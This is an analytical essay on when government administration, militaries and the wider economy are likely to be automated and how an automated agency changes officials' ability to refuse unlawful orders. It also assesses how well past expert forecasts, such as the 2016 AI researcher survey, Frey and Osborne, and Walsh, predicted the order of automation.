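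Accountability rules protect some kinds of government work from automation more than others. Nobody can punish an AI system for a wrongful decision, and one model used by many agencies could repeat the same mistake across all of them. Courts and legislators therefore have good reasons to insist that a human decides whether to refuse a visa or a benefit. They have less reason to object when software files a form, drafts a letter or flags a suspicious claim. Agencies will probably automate routine processing a few years after firms automate similar work, with large differences between countries. Ministers will probably use AI for advice about as early as anyone, and monitoring could come early too. Officials seem likely to keep formal authority over difficult individual cases longest, though an official who merely signs what a model has drafted has little real influence.

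### Whether an official could still refuse

If government administration is automated before the economy, officials can refuse orders only while people still decide cases. Suppose a government orders its benefits agency to cut off members of an opposition party. The agency has 1,000 officers who each decide 2,000 claims a year, and 5% of them refuse. About 100,000 claims then get a fair decision, and the refusals may reach the newspapers. If software controlled by three administrators decided all two million claims instead, and each administrator could block the change and had the same 5% chance of refusing, there would be a 14% chance that at least one would protect every claimant, as in the three-person coup plot. Otherwise, the software would cut off every party member.

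The average claimant is safer in the second case only if each administrator has a veto that the government can't remove. Replacing one stubborn administrator is far easier than replacing 50 stubborn officers, and a government that planned the order in advance would appoint three loyal people. The plotters in *AI-Enabled Coups* would benefit too, since an automated agency would carry out the instructions of whoever held the passwords.

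Obedient software also has a legitimate use. Officials sometimes ignore or quietly dilute instructions from an elected legislature, and Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI could carry them out more faithfully. They also think that more capable systems could treat unusual cases more fairly than the crude rules agencies use now. Both benefits are real, but AI would be just as obedient to someone who had dismissed the legislature.

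If the state falls behind the economy, officials can still refuse orders, but that power matters much less. In the 2030s that Hammond describes, a tax inspector can still decline to audit a critic of the government, but the agency audits hardly anyone. Companies have taken over surveillance and dispute resolution, and their customers can leave if they have a better alternative but can't vote the owners out. Contractors run much of the federal government, so the contractors' executives are best placed to obstruct it. In the 2040s the military spends most of its time on unrest at home, so soldiers' willingness to obey would matter more than any official's if the army still consisted of people.

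## How well earlier forecasts got the order right

Most forecasts of when office, military and government work will be automated give dates that are still years away, but the dates in some older forecasts have begun to arrive. A forecast can be accurate about dates and wrong about order, or the reverse. If a forecast had software replacing claims clerks in 2020 and drone pilots in 2030, it would be right about the order even if both changes came fifteen years late. If it gave 2020 and 2022 instead, it would be wrong about the order if the clerks were replaced two years late and the pilots one year early. The order reverses only when the first change slips, relative to the second, by more than the gap between the two forecast dates.

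### What researchers expected in 2016

The survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* offers the best test, because one group of machine-learning researchers predicted dates for the automation of 32 narrow tasks and four occupations. They gave truck drivers the earliest date for a 50% chance of automation, followed by retail workers and surgeons. AI researchers came last, with dates between 2096 and 2140 depending on where the respondents had studied.

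The respondents agreed on this order much more than on the dates. Those who had studied in North America expected the automation of all jobs 64 years later than those who had studied in Asia. Yet both groups put surgeons third and AI researchers last. They differed only on the order of the first two jobs, with those who had studied in Asia placing retail work about two months ahead of truck driving. This agreement is less reassuring because the two groups did not reach it independently, and researchers who read the same papers may make the same mistakes.

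The order of the narrow tasks was less stable. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), it depended on the form of the question. Respondents who had to name a year gave median answers of 5.5 years for AI to fold laundry and 10 years for it to transcribe speech. Those who had to name a probability thought transcription was more likely within ten years, with a median of 65% against 55% for laundry.

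AI Impacts also warns against ranking the tasks and occupations together. Respondents gave dates of 2049 for writing a bestselling book and 2059 for proving publishable theorems, but both are tasks. The occupation of mathematician would include much else and should have a later date. So although respondents gave the task of proving theorems an earlier date than the occupation of AI researcher, they didn't necessarily think mathematics was easier.

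### The forecasts against events

In the most thorough check of the 32 tasks, Levermore (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, judged that AI had publicly achieved ten by February 2023. The researchers' answers had implied about nine. Newer evidence on mathematics comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, or 42 of 43 problems.

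The table ranks nine of the tasks and, separately, the four occupations.

| Rank in 2016 | Milestone | Date given in 2016 | What has happened | Against the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | | | | |
| 1 | Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by February 2023 (Levermore) | Late |
| 2 | Transcribe speech in a noisy place | 2024 | Done by February 2023 (Levermore) | Early |
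| 3= | Write simple Python programs | 2024 | Done by February 2023 (Levermore) | Early |
| 3= | Handle telephone banking | 2024 | Not by February 2023 (Levermore) | Cannot yet be judged |
| 5 | Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | Not by February 2023 (Levermore); some humanoids ready for simple factory assembly in 2026 (Stanford Emerging Technology Review) | Cannot yet be judged |
| 6 | Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | Not by February 2023 (Levermore); over 70% success on longer written work tasks in 2025 (Mertens and colleagues) | Probably on time |
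| 7 | Outrun the best human over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | Not by February 2023 (Levermore) | Not due |
| 8 | Write a bestselling book | 2049 | Not by February 2023 (Levermore) | Not due |
| 9 | Prove publishable theorems | 2059 | 42 of 43 very hard problems solved by September 2026 (QbitAI) | Probably early |
| **Occupations** | | | | |
| 1 | Truck driver | 2027 | Researchers had moved the date later by 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Not due |
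| 2 | Retail salesperson | 2031 | The same (Grace and colleagues) | Not due |
| 3 | Surgeon | 2053 | The same (Grace and colleagues) | Not due |
| 4 | AI researcher | 2096 or later | Staff at leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code by August 2026 (Binder) | Not due, but looks early |

Several rows rely on a check that is more than three years old, so they don't reflect robots' progress since then, but they still settle some of the order. By February 2023, AI could transcribe speech and write simple programs, but no robot could fold laundry as well as a shop worker. Researchers had expected the physical task to come before the two mental ones. Levermore found the same pattern across the whole list, with AI progressing faster than expected in text and code and slower in robotics and game playing.

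Mathematics could turn out to be a much larger reversal. In 2016 researchers predicted that AI would prove publishable theorems in 2059, 35 years after it could assemble LEGO. The FrontierMath result makes that date look far too late, though it doesn't show that AI has reached the milestone, because solving a given problem is easier than choosing a question and proving something new about it.

Researchers may have made a similar mistake in 2023. According to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, they expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and to prove publishable theorems in 22. That order will be wrong if AI can prove such theorems before it can wire a house.

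Grace and colleagues report that 15 of 18 tasks had later dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys than in 2016. Part of that shift is an artifact of the method, so it doesn't by itself show that researchers corrected their optimism. The fitted curves start at zero on the day of the survey, so they can't represent a task that AI can already do. Researchers in 2016 expected AI to win the World Series of Poker by about 2020, and Levermore judged that it could do so by February 2023. Any answer collected in October 2023 would give a date after October 2023, which counts as a delay from the 2016 forecast.

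### Whether the order was better than a guess

Levermore scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which squares the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and averages the results:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Levermore then changed the forecasts to see what would have made them worse.

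| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As given | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| Every wait 1.5 times as short | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

Shuffling the dates among the tasks worsened the score more than any other change, so the order contained real information. But Levermore shuffled them only once, and another shuffle could have given a different score. The list also includes tasks that were easy to put in order, such as playing Angry Birds, which researchers expected AI to master within four years, and proving publishable theorems, which they expected to take fifty.

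His data allow a more direct test. Pairing each of the 10 tasks that AI had achieved by February 2023 with each of the 22 that it hadn't gives 220 pairs. In 58 of them, the researchers' median dates for the two tasks were the same. In the other 162, the researchers had put the achieved task first 105 times, or 65%. Four tasks had much later dates than the rest: proving theorems, competing in a mathematics contest for students, writing a bestselling book and translating a newly discovered language. Without these four, the researchers were right in 65 of the remaining 122 pairs, or 53%, which is hardly better than chance.

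This result is partly unfair to the researchers. Levermore could count only what laboratories had shown in public, and laboratories may have had other priorities and never tried to win at Angry Birds. If the three video games with the earliest dates are also left out, the researchers were right in 60 of 96 pairs, or 62.5%. Nearly half the tasks also had a median of exactly ten years, probably because people like round numbers, so the survey hardly ranked those tasks against each other. Each task also appears in many pairs, so a different verdict on one task can change the percentage noticeably.

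Even by the more generous figure, more than a third of the pairs were in the wrong order. The tasks were all technical, and the people ranking them were specialists in the technology. Predicting whether a claims clerk's job or a benefits officer's will be automated first also requires knowledge of budgets and law, which most of these specialists don't have.

### Occupations at risk

Three years before the survey, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published the best-known ranking of occupations by risk of automation. They estimated that 47% of US employment was at risk over the next two decades. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports that a small group of economists and machine-learning researchers at a workshop in Oxford first labeled 70 occupations as at risk or safe, choosing only those they felt confident about.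 Frey and Osborne then trained a program on these labels and used it to rank 702 occupations.

The program's reported accuracy on the 70 occupations implies that it agreed with the workshop on about 30 of the 37 occupations labeled at risk and 31 of the 33 labeled safe. This agreement doesn't show whether the program correctly predicted what later happened to the jobs. If the workshop misjudged which abilities would be hard for machines, the program would have spread the mistake across all 702 occupations.

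Frey and Osborne named three barriers to automation: complex perception and manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence. They probably misjudged creativity, which looks like a weaker barrier now that AI can write programs and answer open-ended questions, although the question is not settled, since AI has yet to write a bestseller. Robots still struggle with manipulation. As late as 2017, Walsh listed both manipulation and understanding language among the fundamental problems of AI. Since then, language models have progressed far more in understanding language than robots have in manipulation.

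Walsh asked 200 AI experts, 101 robotics experts and several hundred readers of a news article about a poker-playing program which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. They also estimated when AI would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | Occupations at risk (average, out of 70) | Year with a 50% chance of AI doing most professions |
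|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 29.0 | 2065 |
| AI experts | 31.1 | 2061 |
| Non-experts | 36.5 | 2039 |

Walsh concluded that technical obstacles might give society more time than the public feared. So far, the experts look too cautious. Portfolio reported that by the end of 2024 the forecast date for HLMI, a harder milestone, had moved to 2042, much closer to the non-experts' 2017 forecast than to the experts'. This is a change of opinion rather than an outcome, so it doesn't prove the non-experts right.

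Walsh's comparison provides little evidence about the order of automation, because he reports how many occupations each group chose but not which ones. An AI expert and a newspaper reader could both have picked 30 occupations and agreed on only a few. His two-decade forecast period also runs until 2037, and Frey and Osborne's runs until 2033. Even then, a list of jobs "at risk" will be hard to score, because it predicts which jobs could be automated, while employment figures reflect how far employers have actually adopted the technology.

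### Soldiers and civil servants

Past forecasts for the military and government administration are fewer and vaguer than those for labor. In 2014 the US general Robert Cone suggested that robots might replace part of a brigade. In 2020 Nick Carter, then the head of Britain's armed forces, spoke of robot soldiers in the 2030s. In 2016 the consultancy Deloitte, working with Oxford researchers, estimated how many British public sector jobs machines could take over by 2030. The think tank Reform made its own estimate in 2017.

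Carter's date has not arrived, and it may be impossible to say when his forecast has come true, because that depends on what counts as a robot soldier. Ukraine was already mass-producing drones in 2024, so the forecast came true a decade early if drones count. It is far from coming true if a robot soldier has to search a building or hold a street, as humanoid robots are still too scarce for an army to have bought many as infantry.

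Cone's idea is easier to define but still hard to check. The evidence on weapons in use is about drones and targeting software, which have changed how armies strike but haven't shown that a brigade needs fewer people. A brigade might also automate some posts and add new ones for drone operators and mechanics, in which case its total headcount wouldn't show how many posts had been automated.

The period covered by the British estimates ends in about four years. Job numbers will be a poor test of them too, because a government can automate its paperwork while hiring people for new duties. Straub and colleagues' work on government services suggests that the estimates depend heavily on what counts as automation, since most transactions can be highly automatable even when automating them saves only a small share of officials' working time. An estimate based on tasks could therefore look right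 in 2030 even if one based on jobs looked badly wrong.

Comparing the dates in these forecasts suggests that civil servants will be automated before soldiers, with office jobs going by 2030 and robot soldiers arriving in the years after. That order agrees with the 2016 tasks, where desk work has come sooner than physical work. But none of the forecasters set out to compare the two. A consultancy counted jobs in one country, and a general described his hopes for an army.

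### Whether experts expect too little

More recent forecasts of what AI can do have tended to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late 2025 survey of the expert panel LEAP. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

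The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. A reader commented that the set has only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. With so few problems, the score has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Even so, the experts had expected this result to take five years, and it came within weeks.

Other forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the predictions of 421 people whom the newsletter AI Digest recruited. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

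| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
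| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were close on most of the tests, so large underestimates are not inevitable. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. The group may have differed from LEAP's experts because it paid closer attention to recent trends, but the comparison is loose because the two groups answered different questions.

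The revenue forecast is the closest one here to a forecast of adoption, and it was too low by almost half. Customers were buying AI faster than even this unusually enthusiastic group expected. An outdated starting figure explains some of the error. The companies' annualized revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. But tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion.

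One underestimate of AI revenue over one year is too little to show a general bias about adoption, or that experts underestimate the automation of jobs. A few software firms can spend a great deal on AI while most insurers spend little, and a company can pay for AI without dismissing anyone. US unemployment has barely moved even as revenue has soared. The forecasters also greatly overestimated how much public concern would rise.

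If experts' forecasts are too late by the same number of years in every domain, their predicted order still holds. But if they expect desk work to be automated later than it will be and physical work earlier, as researchers did in 2016, office work will be automated further ahead of soldiers' patrols than the forecasts suggest. Benchmarks can't show which kind of error experts are making, because nearly all of them test work on a computer. These tests also don't measure how soon a ministry will change its rules or an army will trust a machine.

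### How far to trust a forecast order

The 2016 survey is the only one of these forecasts that supports a proper test of order, and it covers only tasks within one field. No earlier ranking of the economy, the military and government administration as wholes can be checked yet. Three domains can be automated in six different orders, so a random guess has a one-in-six chance of being right. A forecaster would need several correct rankings, for different countries or periods, to show any skill.

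The record so far gives little reason to rely on predicted gaps of a few years. For tasks within about a decade of each other, researchers got the order right between 53% and 63% of the time. A forecast that clerks will lose their work three years before benefits officers deserves about that much confidence based on the dates alone, and more if there is a separate reason for the lag, such as a law requiring an official to sign each decision.

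In 2023, the predicted order seemed more reliable for tasks forecast to be automated several decades apart, because AI had achieved none of the four tasks that researchers considered most distant. AI's progress in mathematics now suggests that even then the order can be wrong when one task is mental and the other physical. Correcting the 2016 forecasts for this would mean moving desk work earlier and patrols, repairs and deliveries later. But that correction is based on a single decade in which language models improved much faster than robots. If robots improve as suddenly in the next decade, the corrected forecasts will place physical work too late relative to desk work.
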